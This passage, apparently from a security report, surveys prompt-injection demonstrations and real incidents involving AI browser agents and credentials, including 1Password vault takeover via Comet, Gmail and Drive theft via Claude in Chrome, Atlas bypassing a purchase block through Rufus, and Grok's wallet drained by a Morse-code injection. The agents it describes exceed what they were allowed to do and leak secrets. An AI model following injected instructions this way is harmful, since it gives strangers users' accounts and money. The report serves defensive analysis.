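In a second version, the attacker took over the whole account. Comet began a password change in the account settings, and the extension filled in the current password when the website asked for it. Comet then set a new password that the attacker had chosen and opened the Emergency Kit, a document that 1Password offers for download after a password change. The kit contains the Secret Key, which 1Password requires along with the password to sign in on a new device. 1Password has no copy of this key, so stealing a password or breaching the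 company's servers would not normally be enough to open a vault. Comet sent the attacker the key and the account's email address.

The attacker could then sign in from any computer, and the user's old password no longer worked. Hall and Sen (2026) point out in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* that the extension gives access to one item at a time and has no command for exporting a vault. These limits would have slowed the theft of individual logins, but they make no difference once the attacker owns the account and can read every login, note and recovery code in it.

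### What would have stopped the vault attack

The attack could work only while the extension was unlocked, which lasted eight hours. A user who unlocked it at nine in the morning could be exposed until five in the afternoon, even without using another password. Automatic sign-in let Comet into the vault without a password. Turning it off might not have been enough, because the extension could still have filled in the 1Password login like any other. Zenity Labs therefore says the user would have needed both to disable automatic sign-in and to make the extension ask before filling a password.

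A second factor on the 1Password account would have kept the attacker from signing in, even with the new password and the Secret Key. Single sign-on, in which an employer's login system controls access to the vault, would have prevented the password change, because employees would have needed an administrator's approval to make one. Neither measure would have protected the individual entries, since Comet was already signed in when it read them.

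Zenity reported the attack to both companies on November 3, 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" and argue that the extension did only what a signed-in user could do. That is accurate, but an agent following a stranger's instructions could do the same. In January 2026, 1Password added an option to disable automatic sign-in, but it left automatic sign-in and the long unlock on by default.

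Perplexity improved its detection of injected instructions and made Comet ask for confirmation more often. It also let users block the agent from websites they list. Zenity Labs considers this block the strongest of the measures, because ordinary code enforces it even when injected instructions have misled the model. If 1Password's website had been on the list, the attack would have failed at the third step, but users have to add each site themselves. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* identifies only one of the new hard limits as active by default, a block on opening files stored on the user's computer.

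Perplexity added that block because a similar invitation had made Comet read local files and send them out. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports two bypasses, each of which wrote a file's address in a form the filter did not recognize. Perplexity closed the first gap in February. Persuasion doesn't work on rules enforced in code, but those rules cover only the cases their developers anticipated.

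1Password has since made two further changes. After a separate report, it restricted automatic sign-in to the pages that need it. Previously, any page on its domains qualified, including marketing pages hosted by other companies. This change probably would not have stopped Comet, which used the genuine sign-in page. In July, 1Password introduced a mode that addresses the attack more directly by locking the vault while a compatible agent controls the browser.

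### One mailbox, three more accounts

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents: Comet, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that Zenity had announced $125 million in new funding the same week.

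The attack on Claude went furthest into the user's other accounts. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a user asking for a summary of recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. These led Claude to run the attacker's code inside the signed-in browser. The code sent the attacker a copy of the user's Gmail inbox and gave the attacker's account permission to edit every file in the user's Google Drive, and the user still received the summary.

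The attacker then requested login codes and a password reset for the user's accounts at Slack, X and Claude.ai. The services sent the codes and links to Gmail, where the attacker's code read them as they arrived, without needing the Gmail password. The attack on Dana's shop account in the earlier example worked the same way. A second factor outside the mailbox, such as a code from the user's phone, would probably have stopped all three takeovers.

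Binding the Gmail session to the user's device would not have helped, because all the requests to Gmail came from that device. At Slack or X, binding could even have helped the attacker, who logged in to start a new session that would have been bound to the attacker's own computer.

The Claude.ai account also gave access to the user's past chats, uploaded files and any connections to services such as Google Calendar. One email could therefore expose OAuth grants that the user had made for other purposes. The attacker would have kept access to the shared Drive files even after the user changed the Google password.

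Zenity Labs says the attack also worked in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Claude could run code on a page without separate approval for that site. For the Drive theft, the user approved a plan that looked like a reasonable way to handle the request.

Zenity reported the email attack to Anthropic in December 2025 and the account takeovers in January. Anthropic closed the first report as "Informative". HackerOne, which handles such reports for the company, closed the second as a duplicate, and Anthropic later ruled it ineligible for its disclosure program.

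### Messages, a purchase and a private repository

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes an attack on Atlas, which Zenity's researchers considered the best-protected browser they had tested. The attack began with a comment under a popular post on X. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post, but the comment sent the agent to the attacker's website. Instructions there led it to open WhatsApp and send a phishing message to all of the user's contacts.

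To defend against this, Atlas used classifiers, which are models trained to categorize content, to check pages for signs of an attack and to judge whether the user really meant to act on a sensitive site. A standing instruction also told the agent to confirm with the user before sending a message. The researchers got past the page checks by presenting their instructions in a form the classifiers did not recognize. They got past the other two defenses mainly by making the attack look more like the user's own request. Atlas still marked WhatsApp as a sensitive site while it sent the messages.

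The researchers then had Atlas fill a shopping cart on Amazon and change the delivery address to their own. Atlas stopped at the final purchase button, which OpenAI's code did not let it press. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get past this limit and failed, so they had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant, to place the order. Rufus placed it and charged the user's card.

OpenAI's limit applied to only one button, but the signed-in Amazon session gave the authority to buy, and Rufus could use it too. This is another case of a confused deputy. Amazon would have been better placed to stop the order, for example by requiring fresh proof of identity before shipping to a new address, whether Atlas or Rufus placed the order.

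In another attack, Zenity planted false entries in the browser's history, which the agents later treated as facts about the user. Atlas added the attacker to a private GitHub repository, where the attacker could read the source code and return later. Gemini deleted running servers in the user's Amazon cloud account, and Copilot leaked the user's browsing history. The false entries stay until the user clears the history, so they could mislead the agent again in an unrelated task after the session ends.

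Zenity went beyond the user's accounts in some attacks on Comet and Gemini, using developer tools running on the user's own machine to take control of it. An attacker with that control may be able to collect any credential the agent's software stores there.

Trail of Bits, another security company, reports similar results in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), including stolen data and confused sessions. The paper doesn't name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. Both companies trace the problem to the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading or acting on another but doesn't apply to an agent working across all the user's tabs. Trail of Bits recommends extending the policy to agents.

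### Six agents and a puzzle

In a test published in June 2026, LayerX tricked all six agents it tried: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma). The user opened a web page containing a puzzle and asked the agent to solve it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, which taught the agent that normal rules did not apply. The last step sent the agent to the user's GitHub account, where it copied login details for a server and passed them to the attacker.

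The login details were fake and stored in a text file. The user also had to ask the agent to play a stranger's game, which is a less common request than a summary of recent emails. Still, six different companies built the agents, so the weakness is unlikely to come from one developer's mistake.

The attack began with misuse in place and ended in disclosure. The agent used the GitHub session, which never left the browser, to fetch a login that would have worked without the agent. A broker that hid the GitHub password from the model would not have prevented this, because the stolen login was stored in the account.

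### OpenClaw and the secrets it can read

Kirk and Daly's April 2026 tests of OpenClaw for Okta involved agents that could read credentials directly. One agent posted a Gmail refresh token in a Telegram chat. It warned that the user should revoke the token, but by then anyone in the chat could have copied it.

In another test, Kirk and Daly assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account through which the user normally instructed the agent. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could open the keychain where the computer stores secrets. It agreed that showing an OAuth token in the chat would be unsafe and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. After a restart erased its memory of this, it sent a screenshot to the chat when asked. Together, these steps gave the attacker the token, though each looked less dangerous than handing it over.

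The attacker in this test already controlled the channel the agent was supposed to obey, so the test reveals little about whether a stranger could obtain the token by email. It does show that encrypted storage offers limited protection when the agent can open it. An agent running on Sonnet 4.5 similarly retrieved a Wi-Fi password because the user had once chosen "always allow" for that keychain item.

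One agent disclosed its credentials without being deceived. Kirk and Daly asked it to fill in an inquiry form on the website of an invented pie business, and it put its whole store of credentials in the email address field, including passwords, a key for a software service and a GitHub access token. The agent ran on a small model whose makers had removed the usual safety training, so the result is probably weak evidence about commercial models. In other tests, agents running on Claude often noticed suspicious requests, and one refused to write code that would have exposed the credentials in its context.

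### An ordinary request from a colleague

In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the data-security company Varonis tested whether an email with no hidden instructions could deceive an AI agent. Its researchers connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox filled with invented business records. They ran the agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with and without an instruction to beware of phishing and verify senders.

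| Email | Without the security instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The team leader, "Dan", needs server access during an outage | Sent cloud keys, database logins and server credentials | The same |
| A colleague working from home needs the week's customer export | Sent records of 247 customers | The same |
| A $100 gift card is waiting at a link | Opened the page and entered made-up login details, then recognized the scam | Blocked it |
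| A timesheet application asks for access through Google's real consent screen | Investigated the application and refused | The same |

The agent was best at detecting fraud when the evidence was technical. On the consent screen, it found the address where Google would send the authorization, visited the site and stopped because the site looked suspicious. It was worst at questioning whether a plausible colleague was genuine. It sent "Dan" the credentials even though he was writing from an outside Gmail account, and only afterward recognized that it had broken its instructions. Tan and colleagues found much the same weakness in their email experiment.

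GPT-5.4 was more reluctant than the other model to enter information on outside websites, but both were susceptible to the false colleague.

The rejection of the timesheet application is some evidence that agents can resist a malicious OAuth request, but it comes from a single scenario. Models in ScamWorld accepted some consent screens that asked for too much access, so Varonis might have had more success with an application that had a respectable website.

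### What the vendors have fixed

The researchers' own reports are the main source for how the vendors responded. The table gives the latest status they or the press reported.

| Product | Attack | Vendor's response | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password's extension | Vault opened through Comet | Denied a product flaw, but added settings | Settings optional; vault-locking mode added in July |
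| Comet | Vault opened through Comet | Better detection, more confirmations, site blocking | Site blocking optional |
| Comet | Local files | Block in code, on by default | Zenity got past it twice; Perplexity fixed the first gap |
| Comet | LayerX's puzzle | Closed the report without action | No fix |
| Claude in Chrome | Zenity's email | Closed the report as informative | Unpatched in August |
| Claude in Chrome | LayerX's puzzle | Tried to patch it | Patch failed, according to LayerX |
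| Atlas | LayerX's puzzle | Fixed it | Fixed; browser discontinued in August |
| Atlas | Zenity's comment on X | Acknowledged the risk | No patch; browser discontinued in August |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | LayerX's puzzle | No response | No fix |

The Hacker News gave the same account of the responses to LayerX. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the flaws Zenity found in Claude and Atlas as unpatched when Zenity published them. For the attacks on Gemini and Edge, CTech reported only that some vendors had issued fixes while others considered the behavior intended.

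OpenAI withdrew Atlas without patching Zenity's attack. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI said Atlas would stop working on August 9 and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The desktop app's browser has a password manager and autofill, according to Android Authority (2026). Zenity attributes its results to how browsers like Atlas work, so the replacements may share the weakness, but its attacks were on Atlas.

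Anthropic's users can now log in through the 1Password broker described earlier. 1Password asks for the user's approval in its desktop app, outside the web page where the agent is working. This protects passwords from the kind of theft Comet carried out. The broker would not have prevented the attack on Claude, which used a Gmail session that was already open.

Kirk and Daly credit OpenClaw's developers with fixing bugs quickly and adding security settings. But users decide whether to give an agent all their credentials, and no patch can make that safe.

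### How the cases compare with the designs

The next table sorts the main demonstrations by the form of authority the agent held and by what it did with it.

| Form | Disclosure | Misuse in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stored password | Comet sent out a vault entry; an OpenClaw agent typed its secrets into a web form | Comet used the saved 1Password password to change the account's password |
| Session token | None completed; an OpenClaw agent tried to copy cookies | Comet read the vault; Claude copied mail and shared files; Atlas sent messages and arranged a purchase; LayerX's six agents copied from GitHub |
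| OAuth token | OpenClaw agents disclosed a Gmail refresh token and a screenshot of a token | Varonis' agent searched its mailbox and sent out what it found, probably using OAuth |
| Delegated signing | None | None |

Most of the damage came through signed-in sessions, and the agent did not hand over a session cookie in any of these cases. This fits the prediction that binding a session to a device will not stop a deceived agent. The Comet attack also confirms two predictions about passwords: a broker protects them only if the agent has no other route to the vault, and requiring the current password is useless if the agent's own software can supply it.

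The most valuable secrets were often ones the agent found in data it could read, rather than credentials the user had given it for its task. LayerX's agents found server credentials in a repository, Varonis' agent found cloud keys in old emails, and Claude gave the attacker login codes that arrived during the attack. Hiding or binding the agent's own credential does not protect these secrets. Keeping them out of mailboxes and repositories would help, as would limiting how much of an account the agent can read.

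The evidence on OAuth is limited. Okta showed that an agent can disclose a refresh token, but none of these demonstrations repeated an attack with broad and narrow scopes to measure how much the narrow scopes reduced the damage. None involved a key-bound token or a token limited to one payment. None tested delegated signing either, since the purchase through Rufus used a saved card in an ordinary session. The closest test is Louck and colleagues' attack on AP2's sample code, which is not a product in use.

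## Recorded incidents and attacks in the wild

Real attackers have exploited OAuth tokens, which the researchers' demonstrations barely covered, and delegated signing, which the demonstrations did not cover at all. Thieves stole OAuth tokens from two companies, Salesloft in 2025 and Context.ai in 2026, by breaking into the systems that stored them. Also in 2026, an outsider appears to have got an AI agent at the software company Cline to run malicious code, and another got a chatbot to send away about $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

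### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to possible customers. Many of them gave it an OAuth token for Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, stored these tokens in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that most customers saw Drift as another approved Salesforce app, but that anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud account could also get into their records.

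Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the sequence:

1. Between March and June 2025, an attacker got into the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing and managing source code, and downloaded material from several repositories.
2. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS account and took customers' OAuth tokens.
3. From August 8 to 18, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

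SpecterOps attributes the move from GitHub to AWS to Salesloft's habit of storing deployment secrets in GitHub.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker exported large volumes of data from numerous companies, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. The investigators, who work for Google, think the main purpose was to collect such credentials. Neither they nor Salesloft says how many victims there were or how much money was lost.

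Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift on August 20, 12 days after the first known data theft and almost five months after the intrusion began on March 22. At first, Salesloft believed that only customers with the Salesforce connection were affected. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Those tokens had therefore remained usable for more than a week after the first round of revocations.

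The attacker never deceived an agent. The tokens worked from the attacker's own computers, including through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Binding each token to a key stored in hardware would probably have prevented that, although an intruder inside Drift's systems might still have been able to send requests from there.

### From an AI office tool to Vercel's customers

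In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite whose AI agents could make presentations and documents and act in the user's other applications. An employee of Vercel, the web-hosting platform, signed up with a work account. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's Google settings allowed this. Context.ai has an obvious interest in pointing this out, but the broad grant does explain how a break-in at Context.ai, a small company, affected Vercel's customers.

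Trend Micro, a security company, traces the break-in to an infection at Context.ai in about February 2026 by Lumma Stealer, ordinary malware that steals saved credentials. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS account, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the consumer product down. It did not learn until April 19, at least 19 days after the theft, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens as well, and it learned this partly from information Vercel supplied.

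According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then used access through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, and used that account to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include database passwords and keys for other services. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and the attacker obtained only variables without that mark.

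Vercel does not explain how the attacker used an OAuth token to take over the Google account, which such a token does not normally allow. Access to the employee's mailbox may have helped, as it did in Zenity's attack on Claude.

Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. It did not report any financial loss or say when the attacker first got in, so the time to detection is unknown. It told customers to replace any exposed secrets and warned that deleting their Vercel projects would not be enough, because the stolen secrets could still work elsewhere. The company closed the incident on October 16, six months after announcing it.

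Context.ai's product gave agents access to users' accounts, which makes this case closer to Dana's than the Drift thefts are. But neither company's description of the incident suggests that anyone deceived one of those agents. The attacker stole a token that an agent could use, so they no longer needed the agent.

### Cline and the issue title

Cline makes an open-source AI coding assistant that users had installed about five million times. In December 2025, its developers set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests that people file as GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could file one. The agent's software copied each issue's title straight into the model's instructions, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on.

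Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes how a hostile title could lead to the theft of the credentials Cline used to publish its software. The agent did not hold those credentials, and its GitHub permissions let it read the source code but not change it. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the automated process that published a new version each night. An attacker who got the agent to run hostile code could plant altered files in that store. The nightly process would load them, run the attacker's code and expose the publishing tokens. When Khan tried the first step on his own copy of the project, Claude ran the injected command every time.

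Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. He sent further messages on January 8, January 18 and February 7, got no useful reply, and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry from which developers install software. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token.

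On February 17, someone used the surviving npm token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, the agent that Kirk and Daly tested. Cline withdrew the version and revoked the token about eight hours later. It found no theft of user data. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

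The harm was small because the intruder chose to add something harmless. The token would have let them send malware to those developers, and many developers keep valuable credentials on their computers.

The evidence that an agent was deceived is weaker than that headline suggests. Cline described what an attacker could have done but did not state that the thief did it. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly process between January 31 and February 3, but he called the way in "unclear", with the issue-sorting agent as the most obvious path. The best evidence is in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury used archived GitHub records to recover a deleted issue, dated January 28, with hidden intent in its title. Its author had copied the method from a test project that Khan had left publicly visible, and closed the issue within five minutes.

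Bargury concludes that the person who wrote the hostile issue was probably a bug hunter, because the same account had tested a project that another company had opened to bug hunters. The initial access therefore probably came through an agent. The right token was revoked about 20 days after the issue was posted.

Cline's case shows a weakness in judging an agent by the permissions on its own token. Those permissions were reasonable, but the agent could also run programs on a system it shared with a process that had more privileges. The agent's direct reach was small, and nearly all the damage came from the escalation to that process.

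### The transfer from Grok's wallet

The service Bankr lets people on the social network X trade and send cryptocurrency by posting messages to its bot. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it and treats posts from that account as instructions from the wallet's owner. One such account belongs to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to people who mention it. Anyone who could get Grok to post an instruction to Bankr could therefore spend from Grok's wallet.

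Someone did so in May 2026. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* together give the following account:

1. The wallet received a digital membership pass that unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent it as a gift.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok, reportedly in Morse code.
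3. Grok decoded it and published the result, which was an order to Bankr's bot to send three billion units of a token called DRB.
4. The bot carried out the transfer.

CryptoSlate could not inspect the original message because its author had deleted it, but Bankr confirmed that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue the order. Estimates of the value range from about $150,000 to $200,000.

This is misuse in place through delegated signing. Neither the attacker nor Grok had the private key. Grok could only trigger a signature by posting, and Bankr could not tell a translation exercise from a decision to spend money. Hardy's compiler made much the same mistake when it wrote to the billing file. The first step is unusual because a stranger increased the agent's authority simply by giving it something.

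Revocation could not have helped, because a single transfer took the money and the attacker quickly moved it to a second wallet and sold it. Bankr said that 80% of the funds later came back, which would leave a loss of about $30,000 at the lowest estimate. A group representing DRB holders said that the attacker offered to return the money only after it had obtained his personal details.

An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored posts from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers dropped that rule when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stricter one. CryptoSlate argues that approved recipients and spending limits, enforced outside the model, would have changed the outcome. The limited key in the earlier example works this way, and with a $150 cap the attacker would have gained very little from the Morse code.

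Such limits also protect against mistakes. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* describes an earlier bot, built by an OpenAI developer, that sent all its tokens, worth about $250,000, to a stranger. A coding error caused this loss, the larger of the two, and no attacker was involved.

### What the largest losses imply

| Case | Authority the attacker used | Delay | Known loss | Was an agent deceived? |
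|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Many customers' OAuth tokens | 12 days from first data theft to the main revocation | Records and credentials from numerous companies | No |
| Vercel | One employee's OAuth token | At least 19 days from token theft to its discovery | Secrets belonging to a limited group of customers | No |
| Cline | A software-publishing token | About 20 days from the hostile issue to revocation | About 4,000 downloads of an altered program | Probably |
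| Grok's wallet | The power to trigger a transfer | None: the transfer was immediate and final | $150,000 or more, with 80% returned | Yes |

The most extensive of these losses, the Drift thefts, came from stolen access tokens rather than a deceived agent. They exposed many companies' records, while the attack on Grok drained one cryptocurrency from one wallet. Nobody has estimated the Drift losses in dollars, so the two incidents can't be compared by monetary loss.

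The difference probably reflects how much an attacker gains from each attack. A single intrusion at Salesloft gave the attackers many customers' tokens, whereas a forged bill has to reach and fool each agent separately. The advantage of stealing tokens in bulk may shrink if attackers reuse one injection against many copies of a popular agent. Consumer agents with access to mail and money are also new; Muse launched more than a year after the Drift thefts.

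An agent that never falls for a trick can still expose the accounts of someone like Dana if its maker stores her tokens badly. Training the model to recognize phishing doesn't prevent this. Key binding would help only against token theft, whereas narrow permissions limit the damage from both theft and deception. If the Vercel employee had allowed Context.ai to open only one folder of documents, the stolen token would have been far less useful to the attacker.

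The thefts also suggest what a deceived agent could do with the same tokens. The Drift attacker searched business records for more credentials, just as Varonis' agent found cloud keys in old email. An attacker working through an agent would have the same permissions, but would probably work more slowly and have to keep deceiving it. The Drift thefts are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

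### Phishing aimed at agents

Attackers have been hiding instructions for AI agents on public websites since at least late 2025. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, catalogs examples found on live pages. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that block such pages. One script tried to make an agent subscribe its user to a paid plan by starting a Google login, which an agent in a signed-in browser might be able to complete. Another page contained a hidden instruction to delete a database.

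Unit 42 labeled the database page "critical", but it rated severity by the attacker's goal because it had little information about which methods succeed. Its most elaborate example was an advertisement for military-style glasses that contained 24 attempts to make an automated reviewer approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad-checking agent.

Other companies have since found similar traps. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes how Google looked for injected instructions in a collection of two to three billion web pages a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers examples found by the security company Forcepoint, including attempts to commit financial fraud and steal keys for online services. A Forcepoint researcher noted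 that the effect depends on the agent's privileges, and that a browser agent that can only summarize pages poses little risk.

In July, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns in which attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that AI agents would be more likely to find them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service.

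*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), an October article for the security company Malwarebytes, relays findings from Barracuda, which sells email protection. Some messages carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for an assistant. In another example, the hidden instruction was for a summarizing assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. This could work even if the assistant had no access to a bank account, because a person who trusted its summary could make the payment.

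This resembles the forged electricity bill, except that the attacker uses the agent to deceive the user. It also weakens the confirmation steps described earlier, because the user would already believe the new account number was right when they reached the approval screen.

These observations show that people are trying to deceive agents, but they include no identified user whose agent handed over credentials or money as a result. In autumn 2026 there were apparently more sightings of such attempts, but no newly confirmed losses of this kind. The lack of confirmed losses is only weak evidence that none occurred.

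### Why the record is incomplete

Companies decide how much to disclose about an incident. In September 2025, CyberScoop complained that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account. Salesloft later published a summary that mentions the use of GitHub access tokens but doesn't explain how the attacker got them. Cline published a frank account, but only after Khan had made the flaw public and an anonymous intruder had misused the token. If the intruder had kept quiet, Cline might still believe that it had revoked everything on February 9.

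Some forms of authority also leave more public evidence than others when misused. Anyone can look up a blockchain transfer, and Bankr's bot announced the one from Grok's wallet on X. When a deceived agent forwards a bank statement, the evidence is in a private mailbox. The web searches also miss some attacks. Google's left out social media, where the attack on Grok took place, and a search of web pages cannot find instructions sent by email. Nor does it show how many agents followed the instructions it finds.

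Misusing credentials in place is especially hard to detect because the requests look normal. Salesloft could tell customers to treat any use of a Drift token from an unfamiliar internet address as suspicious. The attacker's requests also carried distinctive software names, which investigators published so that other companies could search their logs for them. If the attacker had instead deceived an agent inside Drift, the requests would have come from the usual addresses and software.

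Even ordinary compromises can go unnoticed until someone investigates another one. When Vercel reviewed its logs after the April attack, it found that a small number of customer accounts showed signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the attack.

If Dana's agent paid $120 to an attacker, the payment would look normal to her bank, and the agent would report that it had paid the bill. She might not find out until the real supplier sent a reminder, and even then she could reasonably assume the supplier's accounts department had made a mistake.

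## Identity standards that tell an agent apart from its user

A payment by Dana's deceived agent looks normal to her bank partly because the bank cannot tell the agent from Dana. If the agent uses her password or signed-in session, the bank attributes everything it does to her, which is called impersonation. The alternative is delegation, in which the service can see that an agent is acting for the user. Standards bodies want delegation to become the normal arrangement so that a service can restrict or block an agent without doing the same to its user.

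### Why impersonation makes containment harder

The distinction between an agent and its user is older than today's AI agents. *RFC 8693*, a 2020 OAuth standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes an impersonator as having all the user's rights within some context and being indistinguishable from the user there. Impersonation can have limits, such as an early expiry, but the service still cannot apply different rules to the agent and the user.

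Suppose Dana's bank wanted to cap payments by agents at $150 a day. Under impersonation, it couldn't do so without capping Dana's own payments too. Fraud checks would also be harder. Checking a balance every hour through the night is normal for an agent and odd for Dana, but if the bank mixes their histories, neither pattern stands out. If the bank becomes suspicious, it can only end the session or lock the account, which shuts Dana out as well.

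According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. With a shared key, the service may not be able to tell which agent made a request or which user it was acting for.

With ordinary OAuth, a service already records which software received each token and can cut off that software alone. But every copy of an agent may share the same software ID, and if the agent passes work to another program, the services that program calls may not receive that ID.

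### A token that identifies both parties

RFC 8693 describes a procedure called token exchange. For Dana's agent, it could work as follows:

1. The agent's software sends the bank's authorization server two tokens. The subject token represents Dana, and the actor token represents the agent.
2. The server checks both. Dana's token may also specify who is allowed to act for her.
3. If the bank's policy permits it, the server issues a new token that identifies both Dana and the agent.
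4. The agent presents the new token to the bank's payment service.

The new token might be a JSON Web Token, a set of named fields, or claims, that the issuer signs. Its contents could be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "payments",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {"sub": "bill-agent"}
}
```

The first three claims give the issuer, the service the token is for and the time it expires. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, Dana, and the "act" claim identifies the actor, her agent. Because the bank signed the whole token, the agent cannot delete the "act" claim and pass as Dana.

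With this token, the bank can cap the agent's payments, compare its requests with its own past behavior, and block it while Dana continues to use her account. The standard provides the information for these controls but does not require them. It also does not guarantee a delegation token, because the authorization server decides whether to include the actor. If the software sends only a subject token, the exchange can only result in impersonation.

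The bank's rules for the agent also work only if the agent has no other way into Dana's account. If it can use Dana's signed-in browser, it could make the payment there as Dana.

### Recording a chain of agents

Dana's inbox agent might find the electricity bill and pass the payment to a second agent. RFC 8693 records this by placing one actor inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
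    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "inbox-agent"}
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and each layer inside it goes back one step.

This record is more useful to an investigator than to a bank trying to stop a payment. The standard requires a service to base its decision on the token's main claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. Even if the bank knew that a forged bill had fooled the inbox agent, it would have to judge this request by the payment agent's permissions. Token exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the old token may not cancel the new one.

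According to a draft submitted to the IETF, RFC 8693 also does not define how to preserve and check a delegation chain over several token exchanges. The draft proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain the service sees and whether it can verify the chain cryptographically. A company may not want every service to see the full chain, because it reveals which other agents and suppliers handled a task. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token.

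### Proving which agent is asking

An actor claim is only as reliable as the authorization server's knowledge of which program is asking. Workload identity systems provide that knowledge for programs running on servers. SPIFFE, the best known, checks properties of a running program and issues it a short-lived identity document, which it replaces automatically, so the program does not need a permanent secret that an attacker could steal. WIMSE, an IETF working group, is developing ways to use workload identities across systems.

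These systems work best where one organization controls the computers. South (2025) notes in the OpenID Foundation whitepaper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that SPIFFE relies on knowledge and control of the infrastructure. Dana's bank cannot inspect the servers of the company that runs her agent, so it would have to trust that company's account of what is running there.

Agents that click through websites are harder to identify. South writes that they effectively impersonate the user and bypass the controls built into programming interfaces. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, would have the agent's platform sign its web requests so that sites could tell which company's agents sent them. Visa's protocol for shopping agents has a similar purpose. Such a signature does not show what Dana permitted, but it would let her bank treat the agent's clicks differently from hers. That would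 be valuable because most of the damage in the demonstrations on shipped products came through signed-in sessions, where no OAuth actor claim is involved. South warns that signatures could also divide the web, with sites admitting recognized agents and restricting anonymous ones.

### Finished standards, drafts and guidance

Much of the work specific to AI agents is unfinished. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to develop it but has not approved its contents.

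*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) is the most advanced agent draft in this group. The WIMSE group adopted it, and a working-group draft had replaced the original by September. The version the IETF posted in July explains how to apply WIMSE and OAuth to agents without defining a new protocol. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also applies WIMSE to agents, but it is an individual draft from Huawei.

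Another IETF proposal, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, covers access from one workplace application to another. When an agent needs a token for the company's calendar, for example, the employer's login system would confirm the employee's identity. The employer could then decide centrally which connections to allow, instead of leaving each employee to click through a consent screen.

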